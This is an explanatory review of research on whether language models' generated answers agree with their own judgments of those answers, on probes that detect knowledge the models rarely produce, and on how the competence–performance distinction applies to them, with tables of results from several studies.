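Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether the text was an example. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%. Random answers would give 50%. The rate was 2% or less for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, and about 5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does not.

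*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports a wider set of tests on ten models. It points out that many automated systems, such as a coding agent that writes a change and then reviews it, depend on consistency. The table shows results from three of the tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the last test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then tried to answer it.

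| Model | Valid example | Invalid example | "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

These models nearly always accepted their own valid examples, but on the rewritten questions their agreement was not clearly better than chance. The standard errors in that column are between 0.16 and 0.21, so the differences between the three models may be noise. A low score also doesn't show which step failed. The model may have written a question in which one of the other options was still correct, and then answered it correctly.

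Mancoridis and Hitzig also tested the models on medical cases in which physicians had confirmed earlier errors by language models. More consistent models repeated more of these errors, even after the researchers accounted for benchmark scores. A validator that shares the generator's mistakes would produce this pattern, but a correlation across ten models can't establish the cause.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) measured how accurately newer models write facts and how accurately they verify them. The facts were stock index values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The verification score is the average of a model's accuracy at accepting true values and its accuracy at rejecting altered ones. GPT 5.4 wrote 45% of the facts correctly and scored 73% on verification. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 65% correctly and scored 83%.

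Guessing could account for almost all of this average difference. Suppose a model knows a share g of the facts, writes and verifies those correctly, and guesses on the rest. Its verification score will be

g + (1 − g)/2

With g = 0.45 the formula gives 72.5%, and with g = 0.65 it gives 82.5%. Three of the four smaller models also score within two percentage points of the formula's prediction. The fourth, GPT 5.4 nano, scored 39%. It wrote no correct facts, often because it declined to answer.

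Some differences don't show up in the averages. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 wrote the correct score half the time, so the formula predicts 75% accuracy at verification. The model accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, an average of 84%, so it could recognize some scores that it didn't write. More reasoning did not close the gap for either large model. It made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept both true and false statements, with acceptance of true ones rising from 82% to 90% and rejection of false ones falling from 64% to 61%.

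### Comparing scores over all the candidates

Tests of a model's own answers don't cover the other answers it could have given. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that the generator and validator should agree about those too, because people use models to evaluate text from any source. In one of their examples, Gemma 2 2B's most probable next word after "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It agreed that poodles are mammals, yet gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of".

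They compute two log-odds for every question and candidate answer y:

l_G = log [ P(y | question) / (1 − P(y | question)) ]

l_V = log [ P(Yes | question about y) / P(No | question about y) ]

The paper RankAlign computes the generator score, l_G, from only the first token of the answer. It measures consistency as the correlation between l_G and the validator score, l_V, across all candidate answers. Its training method, also called RankAlign, takes two candidates at a time and raises the validator's probability of "Yes" for the one with the higher generator score, relative to the other. Training raised the correlation by 31.8 points on average, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

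The gain sometimes had a large downside. The table shows Gemma 2 2B before and after training. The last column is the average of one divided by the correct answer's rank among all the tokens the generator could produce. It is given as a percentage, so 100% would mean the correct answer always came first.

| Task | Correlation | Generator's ranking of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a category (poodle, mammal) | 76.4 → 94.2 | 19.4% → 22.1% |
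| Finding a synonym in context | 58.4 → 76.6 | 17.9% → 0.02% |
| Trivia, correct answers only | 19.4 → 56.8 | 52.8% → 9.6% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage, correct answers only | 6.1 → 60.0 | 79.0% → 52.9% |

If every correct synonym had the same rank, 17.9% would correspond to a rank between fifth and sixth, and 0.02% to a rank of about 5,000th. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.2%, or about 500th.) With either figure, the generator's ability to produce synonyms collapsed, while the validator's ability to recognize them improved slightly.

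Correlation can rise during such a collapse because lowering every candidate's log-odds by the same amount doesn't change it. The generator's ranking of incorrect synonyms also fell to almost nothing, which suggests that training made all the candidates improbable together. RankAlign adjusts the validator's answers, but the same network produces the generator's probabilities, and nothing in the training objective keeps them from changing. Two Llama 3.2 models kept most of their generator accuracy on trivia and last words, so the damage isn't inevitable.

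Rodriguez and colleagues also trained the generator to match the validator's ranking. This raised the correlation less, and on synonyms it lowered the correlation from 58.4 to 47.1.

### What the relationship should be

Perfect correlation is a questionable goal when the generator has to split its probability among several right answers, such as the noble gases helium and oganesson, or among several wordings of one answer. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, three of the RankAlign researchers later worked out how the generator's and validator's probabilities should relate. They start from an idealized agent whose answers and verdicts come from the same beliefs.

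Let x be a question and y a possible answer. A belief state v marks every possible answer as valid or invalid. The agent may be unsure which state is right, so it gives each one a probability p(v | x). The validator's probability for y is the total probability of the states in which y is valid:

p_V(y | x) = Σ p(v | x), summed over states in which y is valid

When someone asks for a correct answer, the agent in state v says y with probability π(y | v, x). This is zero if y is invalid in v, because the agent never says what it believes to be wrong. The generator's probability is the average over all states:

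p_G(y | x) = Σ p(v | x) × π(y | v, x)

When someone asks for an incorrect answer, the agent says y with probability π′(y | v, x), which is zero if y is valid in v. The average is

p_G′(y | x) = Σ p(v | x) × π′(y | v, x)

Now let a be the average probability of saying y as a correct answer in the states where y is valid, and b the average probability of saying y as an incorrect answer in the states where y is invalid. Both averages weight each state by its probability. Since no other states contribute to either sum,

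p_G = p_V × a

p_G′ = (1 − p_V) × b

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives the theorem:

p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) × r, where r = b / a

The left side is the validator's odds that y is valid. The theorem requires p_V to be strictly between zero and one.

Dividing by p_G′ can remove the effect of an answer's rarity. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that helium and oganesson are both valid. It gives helium as a correct answer 60% of the time when helium is valid, and as an incorrect answer 6% of the time when helium is invalid. For oganesson, the figures are 0.1% and 0.01%. Then p_G is 600 times higher for helium, but p_G/p_G′ is 990 for both elements. With r = 0.1, the odds are 99 to 1 for both, which matches the agent's 99% confidence.

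### When r is not one

Nobody can compute r for a real model because it depends on unobservable belief states. The paper's training method, FLORA, therefore sets r to 1. This assumes that a given answer is about as likely to come up when it is wrong and someone wants a wrong answer as when it is right and someone wants a right one.

The assumption can fail badly. Suppose an agent must name a noble gas, choosing from the seven elements in helium's column of the periodic table. It is certain that six of them are valid answers and gives oganesson a 0.8 probability of being valid. If oganesson is valid, the agent says it 5% of the time, so p_G = 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

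In the other belief state, oganesson is the only invalid answer, so an agent that wants to give an incorrect answer has to say it, and b = 1. In the first state, no incorrect answer exists, so the agent stays silent when someone asks for one. Therefore p_G′ = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The theorem gives r = 1/0.05 = 20 and odds of (0.04/0.2) × 20 = 4, which match the agent's actual odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Setting r to 1 gives odds of 0.2, or a probability of about 17%, for an answer that the agent considers 80% likely to be valid.

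The error can also go the other way. If the agent can reply with any word, oganesson is only one of very many possible incorrect answers, and b might be only 0.0001.

| If oganesson is invalid, it is | p_G | p_G′ | r | True odds | Odds with r set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only invalid answer | 0.04 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 |
| One of very many | 0.04 | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 4 | 2,000 |

FLORA partly avoids this problem because it compares only answers to the same question. If r is 0.002 for every answer to a question, leaving r out multiplies all the odds by 500 and doesn't change their order. The method can still rank answers wrongly when r varies among them. For example, a popular misconception may be much more likely to be offered as a wrong answer than an obscure element is.

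### When a gap is a contradiction

The theorem's assumptions help separate contradictions from harmless differences. Since a is a probability, it can't be greater than one, so p_G = p_V × a means that p_G can't be greater than p_V. An agent that meets these assumptions may accept an answer it rarely gives, because its wording is unusual or because there are many others to choose from. But it can't give an answer 60% of the time and put the probability that the answer is valid at only 30%. This check doesn't require knowing r.

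A model can reasonably violate even this limit if it has to give its best guess. Suppose a model gives three teams probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of having won an old match. If it always names the most likely team, p_G for that team is 1. When asked whether this answer is correct, "No" is the better reply, because the answer is 60% likely to be wrong. Models using greedy decoding behave this way, and post-trained models with very narrow distributions come close. The idealized agent doesn't, because it only gives answers that are valid in its current belief state.

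A forced choice would be a better test. If the model named the first team but chose the second when given both, uncertainty alone wouldn't explain the difference. Uncertainty is also an unlikely explanation for ChatGPT's judgment about 7 + 8, although a bias toward answering "False" might have caused it.

A model's verdicts can also contradict each other while its written answers look correct. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, then trained them further with a different answer replacing the original. The models switched to writing the new answer but still accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Testing whether models accept their own answers would miss this, because they accept the answer they now write.

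The training texts never stated that the old answer had become false, so the models may have learned the new fact as an addition to the old one. Something similar happens with real facts that change. When asked about the song at a given rank in a weekly music chart, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models were less likely to reject a song that held that rank in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten.

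### Training with corrected scores

FLORA trains the generator to rank answers as the validator does, using log p_G − log p_G′ as the generator's score. One version estimates p_G′ by prompting the model for an incorrect answer. The other replaces p_G′ with the answer's probability when no question is given, similar to Holtzman and colleagues' correction for multiple-choice questions. Both versions also train on some answers labelled correct or incorrect.

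The researchers tested three tasks: following detailed instructions, writing Python functions, and naming members of a category. An example from the first task shows why raw scores are a problem. The prompt asked for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The generator gave a high score to a short email with too few placeholders and a lower score to one that met the requirement, while the validator judged both correctly.

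Correcting the scores helped on the instruction task even before training. Gemma 2 9B's raw scores ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 57.5% of the time. The rate rose to 64.5% when the researchers corrected with the prompt for incorrect answers, and to 81.0% when they corrected with the probability of the answer alone. Part of the apparent disagreement between generator and validator therefore came from how common the answers were. But on the programming task, correcting with the probability of the answer alone lowered the correlation with the validator from 34.1 to 22.4.

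The next table shows results after training. The first number in each cell is the percentage of the time that the corrected generator score ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, and the second is the correlation with the validator. The FLORA column gives results for whichever version ranked answers better, which slightly favours FLORA.

| Task and model | Untrained | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
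| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 / 35.5 | 74.9 / 29.9 | 85.1 / 62.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen3.5 9B | 69.3 / 21.5 | 75.4 / 32.8 | 79.6 / 43.3 |
| Programming, Gemma 4 31B | 72.9 / 22.4 | 86.9 / 40.9 | 94.2 / 76.3 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5 9B | 65.7 / 30.4 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 88.9 / 68.5 |
| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 / 48.0 | 91.6 / 75.2 | 92.5 / 73.8 |
| Categories, Qwen3.5 9B | 73.5 / 42.9 | 88.2 / 70.4 | 88.2 / 69.4 |

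FLORA clearly beat RankAlign on instructions, and on programming with Gemma 4. RankAlign did about as well as FLORA on categories, where answers are short, and slightly better on programming with Qwen3.5. Ordinary training on the labelled answers beat both methods at ranking in the Qwen3.5 programming test, with 94.1%.

The correction contributed to the gains. When the researchers removed it from training but still used it for scoring, Gemma 4's programming results fell from 94.2 to 87.9 for ranking and from 76.3 to 60.2 for correlation. The version of the correction that prompts for incorrect answers follows the theorem more closely, but training with it left Gemma 2 at 60.8% for ranking on instructions, well below the untrained model. The comparison was somewhat unfair to this version because the final scores on that task used the other one.

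With FLORA, Gemma 4's accuracy as a validator on programming rose from 71.4% to between 85.8% and 88.3%, depending on the version, while its accuracy on categories fell by at most 2.5 points. FLORA therefore did not improve agreement by making the validator worse.

All these results concern fixed sets of answers, many written by other models. A corrected score isn't the probability that a model will write an answer, so a better ranking may not change what a user sees. The researchers did not test whether FLORA improves the answers that models write with greedy decoding.

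## Correct answers a model can recognize but does not generate

A model asked to judge an answer can misstate its judgment in its output. Researchers can instead look for the judgment in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while predicting the next token. If the activations separate right answers from wrong ones better than the output does, the model may encode facts that it rarely or never generates.

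### Linear probes

Each layer of a network represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A linear probe multiplies every number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)))

Here the h values are the hidden state, the w values are the weights and b is a constant. Researchers run the model on answers labelled correct or incorrect and adjust the weights until p is high for the correct ones. The model itself doesn't change.

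The model's output layer is similar to the probe, since it computes the raw score of each possible next token as a weighted sum of the last hidden state. But its weights come from training on text, while the probe's come from training on the researchers' labels. A probe can therefore pick up a pattern that the output layer doesn't use, or it can simply learn the task from the labels.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. High selectivity rules out a probe that could learn anything, but not one that relies on a cue such as how famous a name is, because random labels are unrelated to that cue too.

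### Knowledge as correct ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For a given question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and apply a scoring rule S that uses information from the model:

K = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (all pairs)

A K of 1 counts as full knowledge of the fact under that rule. A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its activations gives a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

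They compared a probe with three output scores. The first was the string probability of the answer. The second normalized that probability for length by taking its nth root for an answer of n tokens. The third was P(True), from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The model sees the question with a proposed answer and has to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. P(True) is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B".

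One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | String probability | Length-normalized | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
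| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. By string probability, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count toward K. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs. It gives both correct answers a probability below 0.5, so it would have rejected them as a yes/no judge, but this doesn't affect K because K depends only on the order.

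### The experiment

Gekhman and colleagues tested post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, each model generated one greedy answer and 1,000 random samples, and another model compared these answers with the one in a database. The database answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions, and in those cases the researchers added it to the list of answers.

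The probe had a higher average K than any output score for every model and question type. P(True) was always the best output score, and the probe's K was higher by an average of 40% (14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma). These percentages are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the database answer above every wrong answer even though the model never generated it. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which required that no sample be correct in any wording.

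Using the probe to choose among the samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% with greedy decoding. If the database answer had always been among the options, accuracy would have been 32.0%. Most of the possible gain therefore depended on answers that the models hadn't produced.

### What the probe may have learned

Gekhman and colleagues took several steps to keep their probe from learning the facts, or a shortcut, from its labels. They removed test questions from the training set and made sure that people named in training questions about marriage didn't reappear as answers in the test. They also trained the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one from the same model. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, which wouldn't help it rank answers to a single question.

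The probe could still rely on some shortcuts. In the Volvo example, a rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also get 8/8. Even with the precautions, the same manufacturer can be the right answer in both training and testing, so the probe could learn which companies are often the right answer.

Another weakness of the training pairs is that the correct answers were greedy choices that matched the database's wording, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2 and so tend to be less probable and sometimes odd. A probe could learn to prefer probable answers, but that can't explain the 9%, where the winning answers were very improbable. A probe could also learn to prefer names worded as in the database, which could contribute to the 9% because the added answers came from the same database.

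Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured such cues in a different task, where a model had to say whether a conclusion followed from some premises. They report AUC, the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one. A probe on Qwen3-0.6B reached 0.962 with the premises and 0.817 without them, so much of its success came from cues in the conclusions themselves. But when the invalid conclusions only swapped the roles of the people or things involved, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without. The same test would be useful for factual questions. A probe given "Volvo Buses" and "BMW" without the question should do no better than chance if the answers contain no such cues.

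*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim et al., 2026) provides a rough baseline for facts. It used OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Linear probes scored between 71% and 83% on facts from that data, depending on the model and the source, and between 51% and 64% on events that happened after the models' release. The models can't have learned the later events, so any success on them has to come from cues or good guesses. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also removed every question about later events that a model could answer.

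A probe may also detect something related to truth rather than truth itself. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling a strong association. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a real association between Obama and the city. On a Llama model, error-detection methods had an AUC of 0.48 to 0.69 for mistakes based on such associations, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other mistakes.

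Probes are also sensitive to wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that typos, translation and unusual word order made true and false statements harder to separate, even for probes trained on the altered text. In the main comparison, P(True) degraded more than the probes did. This sensitivity matters for the hidden-knowledge result because the full definition averages K over all paraphrases of a question, while the experiment used one wording of each. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for correctness didn't transfer reliably to markedly different tasks.

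It is also unclear how much of the information a probe detects is specific to one model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Another model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own. On questions where the models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for maths. A model's activations therefore seem to contain a little private information about factual recall, but predicting whether a model will answer correctly is a different task from ranking answers.

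### Whether the output holds the same information

Gekhman and colleagues point out that a single internal score is enough to demonstrate hidden knowledge, so they didn't need to find the best probe. But their definition requires the probe to beat every output score, and the experiment tested three. Unlike the probe, which was trained on 2,000 questions, none of the three learned from labelled answers. A stronger output score might close part of the gap. For example, Kadavath and colleagues found that models judged an answer more accurately when the prompt also showed several other answers they had sampled.

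Villuri and colleagues argue more broadly that most "hidden" knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200 of their logic questions, though the correct answer to half was "NO". Yet the difference between its raw scores for "YES" and "NO" separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the eight-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage in AUC was only 0.008. The smallest base model showed the same bias towards "YES", so post-training wasn't the source.

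A misplaced threshold can't explain the 40% gap, however, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change their order, and so doesn't change K. In the logic task, the probe added little to the ranking, and the same may be true for factual questions. But the logic prompt contains everything the model needs, whereas the questions about spouses and record labels require it to recall a fact. It is still unclear whether better output scores would shrink the gap as much for facts.

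### What 1,000 samples can rule out

An answer with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. If an answer doesn't appear, the usual 95% upper limit on its probability is about 0.3%. The stricter count of 7.2% also required the database answer to have a string probability below 1%, but this adds almost nothing, since an answer at 1% would be missing from 1,000 samples only about four times in 100,000. These answers are rare under the prompt, but the model may still be able to produce them.

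Ranking a supplied answer is also easier than finding it. A random ranking puts one right answer above n wrong ones with probability 1/(n + 1). The 9% of questions are about 16% of those on which every sample was wrong. Random ranking would put the right answer first about that often if there were about five wrong answers per question, but only 2% of the time if there were 50. This objection applies less to the 40% gap, because P(True) also judges supplied answers.

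The prompt mattered too, since it told the models to return only the answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) later asked newer models the same four types of question, with and without reasoning first. In every model, reasoning increased the share of questions answered correctly at least once in up to 100 samples. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on these questions was 45.7% without reasoning and 55.4% when they replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times. Recalling related facts helped further. An answer that a model seems unable to generate under one prompt may therefore be fairly likely under another.

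Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, interpret hidden knowledge as facts that a model needs the right context to recall. They tested 13 models without looking at activations. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but couldn't directly recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning.

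Part of that difference comes from the definitions. A model had to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact, but had to answer all four questions correctly to count as recalling it. A model that passed each test or question independently 93% of the time would appear to have encoded 99.5% of the facts and to recall 75%. Reversed questions give stronger evidence of a gap between recognizing and producing an answer. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed it. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models could recognize the link in both directions but had more trouble producing the answer to reversed questions.

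Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, edited activations to try to make models generate answers they could recognize. They studied base and post-trained models with one to eight billion parameters. In many failures, the right answer's first token was readable in the middle layers, where it scored above the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question. They then raised that token's support in the last hidden state to the level typical of successful answers. In most of the models, this ranked the right first token highest in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong, so finding the beginning of an answer with a probe doesn't show that the model can complete it.

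## Competence and performance in language models

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. For example, a student may know the material but fail the exam. Similarly, a language model may rank the right answer first internally but never write it. Researchers disagree about whether the distinction applies to language models and, if it does, whether a model's internal rankings or its written answers come closer to its competence.

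### What the distinction was for

*Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) defines competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of that language in real situations. People abandon sentences halfway, lose track of what they were saying and make slips. A grammar that had to reproduce these errors would treat every slip as a rule of English. Chomsky's theory therefore describes an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and has no memory limits or distractions.

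One of Chomsky's examples begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Most readers get lost because they have to hold two unfinished clauses in memory while they read a third. But the rules that produce "the boy who the students recognized" also produce the longer phrase, and Chomsky argues that no change to the rules could exclude the hard sentences. He calls such a sentence grammatical but unacceptable. Acceptability is how natural and easy to understand a sentence is. It belongs to performance, while grammaticality belongs to competence.

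Linguists infer competence in this sense from evidence. Chomsky used recorded speech and speakers' intuitions, and he warned that what speakers report about their own knowledge can be wrong. He knew of no reliable test of grammatical knowledge, and thought that linguists would have to check any proposed test against clear cases.

### Katzir's argument

The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that a language model has no such gap between knowledge and behavior. His argument has four steps, the second of which follows Hu and Levy's reading of him:

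1. People who misread a sentence with nested clauses often get it right when they have more time. Their recovery shows that they knew the rule and that limited memory got in the way.
2. A language model computes its next-token probabilities by a fixed calculation from its weights and the preceding text, and it completes that calculation every time.
3. Extra time or memory is therefore of no use to a model that has failed.
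4. So nothing comes between what a model knows and what it does, and when it fails, its knowledge is at fault.

For example, Katzir asked GPT-3.5 about the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". The model's answer was that the sentence was nonsensical, and this didn't change when he told it to think longer. GPT-4 seemed to handle such sentences well, which he took as a sign of better competence.

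The second step is correct, but the third doesn't follow from it. A pocket calculator also performs a fixed calculation. If its display fits only eight digits, it will fail on every longer product, even though its method of multiplication is sound.

The third step is also false of current models, which often do better when they write out their reasoning first. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that the standard network design can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and that each extra token allows more computation. Even filler can help. Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled more facts after many repetitions of "Let me think." GPT-3.5's second attempt was a poor test of whether written reasoning helps, because the model restated its conclusion without working through the clauses.

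Katzir could reply that written reasoning changes the input, so the model's response to the original text stays the same. But a person who takes notes changes their input too. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model, Huginn, that can repeat its internal computation without writing anything. In one test item, someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars has to buy larger jars because something was too big. Huginn gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks" after a few repetitions, but favored "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. The weights and the text hadn't changed, so the first failure came from too little computation.

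### Matching the test conditions

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should take the same care with machines that psychologists take with infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in midair than at one that rests on a surface. They know something about gravity, but their poor control of their hands hides it.

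Firestone writes mainly about programs that recognize images. One such program labels a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But the program has to pick from a fixed list of labels, while people can describe the pattern freely. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the program's labels, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict. Part of the apparent difference in vision therefore came from comparing forced choice with free description.

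Other differences between people and networks remain under fair conditions. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when classifying two abstract shapes as the same or different, which people find trivial. People and networks both had only two possible answers, and human limitations can't explain the gap because people did better. Firestone concludes that this difference is probably deep.

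Andrew Lampinen argued in 2023 that language models and people should be tested under matched conditions. According to Millière and Rathkopf, an earlier study by Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than models at subject-verb agreement in nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given only the test sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

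The models may have learned something about these sentences from the examples, so the result doesn't prove that they had the full ability beforehand. But the people may also have learned something from practice and feedback, so the original comparison couldn't show that people had the greater competence.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises a related problem of fairness. Linguists usually dismiss people's agreement errors as slips, yet some expect near-perfect accuracy before crediting a model with the same competence. If interference inside the network causes some of a model's errors, researchers could reasonably discount those too. And if people's knowledge of grammar is less perfect than linguists assume, their errors should also count as evidence of what they know.

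Researchers can disagree about which demands are irrelevant to an ability. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, so a verdict on a model's competence depends on which conditions count as ideal. They describe a dispute about letter puzzles in which the solver must apply the change from ABC to ABE to another group of letters. Models matched people on these puzzles but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One side concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The other replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without running code.

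We can't tell from accuracy alone whether counting is part of the ability. Millière and Rathkopf suggest checking whether the failure arises in parts of the network that play no role when the model succeeds.

### String probabilities as competence

Hu and Levy found that string probabilities were mostly more accurate than prompted judgments. They propose that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, the information in a model's string probabilities corresponds to its competence and its behavior when prompted corresponds to its performance. On this view, a model that gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" would know the agreement rule, even if it picks the wrong sentence in a forced choice.

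*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to false-belief tests, which check whether someone can track another person's mistaken belief. A base model that can't answer in the required format may still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

One objection is that string probabilities reflect far more than grammar. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) lists word frequency, ambiguity, idioms and plausibility among the other influences. Length and style also affect probability. A good minimal pair removes most of these influences, but a researcher must already know the rule to design one.

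Scoring is also a task, although it usually demands less than answering a question. The model has to predict text in a context the researcher chose, with a particular tokenization and limited computation. Huginn's preference for "jars" was a string score, and it hid an ability that more computation revealed. A trailing space in a prompt can also hide an ability.

More recent results are harder to reconcile with the proposal. In White and Arase's grammar tests, all three of the large base models in the earlier table, as well as their post-trained versions, were more accurate when tested with yes/no questions than with plain string scores. If string probabilities contained all of a model's competence and prompts only added obstacles, prompted answers might match string scores but shouldn't reliably beat them. A defender could plausibly reply that the string scores measured competence imperfectly,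 but this treats string probability as one source of evidence about competence, which is closer to Chomsky's original use of the term.

### Task demands and model size

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tests a prediction from child psychology. A task demand is a difficulty in a test that is separate from the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, putting arithmetic into word problems adds a task demand because the child must also understand the story. Using larger numbers makes the test harder but doesn't add a task demand, because the extra difficulty is still arithmetic.

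Young children often fail a demanding version of a task and pass a simpler one. Hu and Frank expected smaller models to show the same pattern, with a larger gap in performance between the two versions than bigger models have. If the smaller models lacked the ability, they should do badly on both versions.

They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families, on four tasks:

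| Task | More demanding format | Less demanding format | Did the gap shrink with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of digits | Write the missing digits | Score the listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Trick questions | Write the answer | Score the correct and the tempting answer | Not significantly |
| Last word of a passage | Score the word after a question about what comes next | Score the word directly after the passage | Yes (p = 0.005) |
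| Grammar | Choose sentence 1 or 2 | Score both sentences | Yes (p = 0.046) |

The grammar task used 650 pairs from BLiMP and a second set of minimal pairs. Hu and Frank presented each pair to the models in both orders and averaged the results.

Not every family followed the trend. Pythia's gap hardly changed with size on the digit patterns and trick questions. On grammar, Pythia and OLMo models of every size did little better than chance when they had to choose a sentence, so their gap could not shrink. Hu and Frank suspect that Pythia differed because its developers trained it on about a tenth as much text as the others.

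They also tested OLMo 7B on digit patterns and last words at ten points in its training. Both abilities appeared earlier in the less demanding formats. Direct scores for the last word leveled off quickly, while scores after the question kept rising. When a model seems to acquire an ability therefore depends partly on how the ability is measured.

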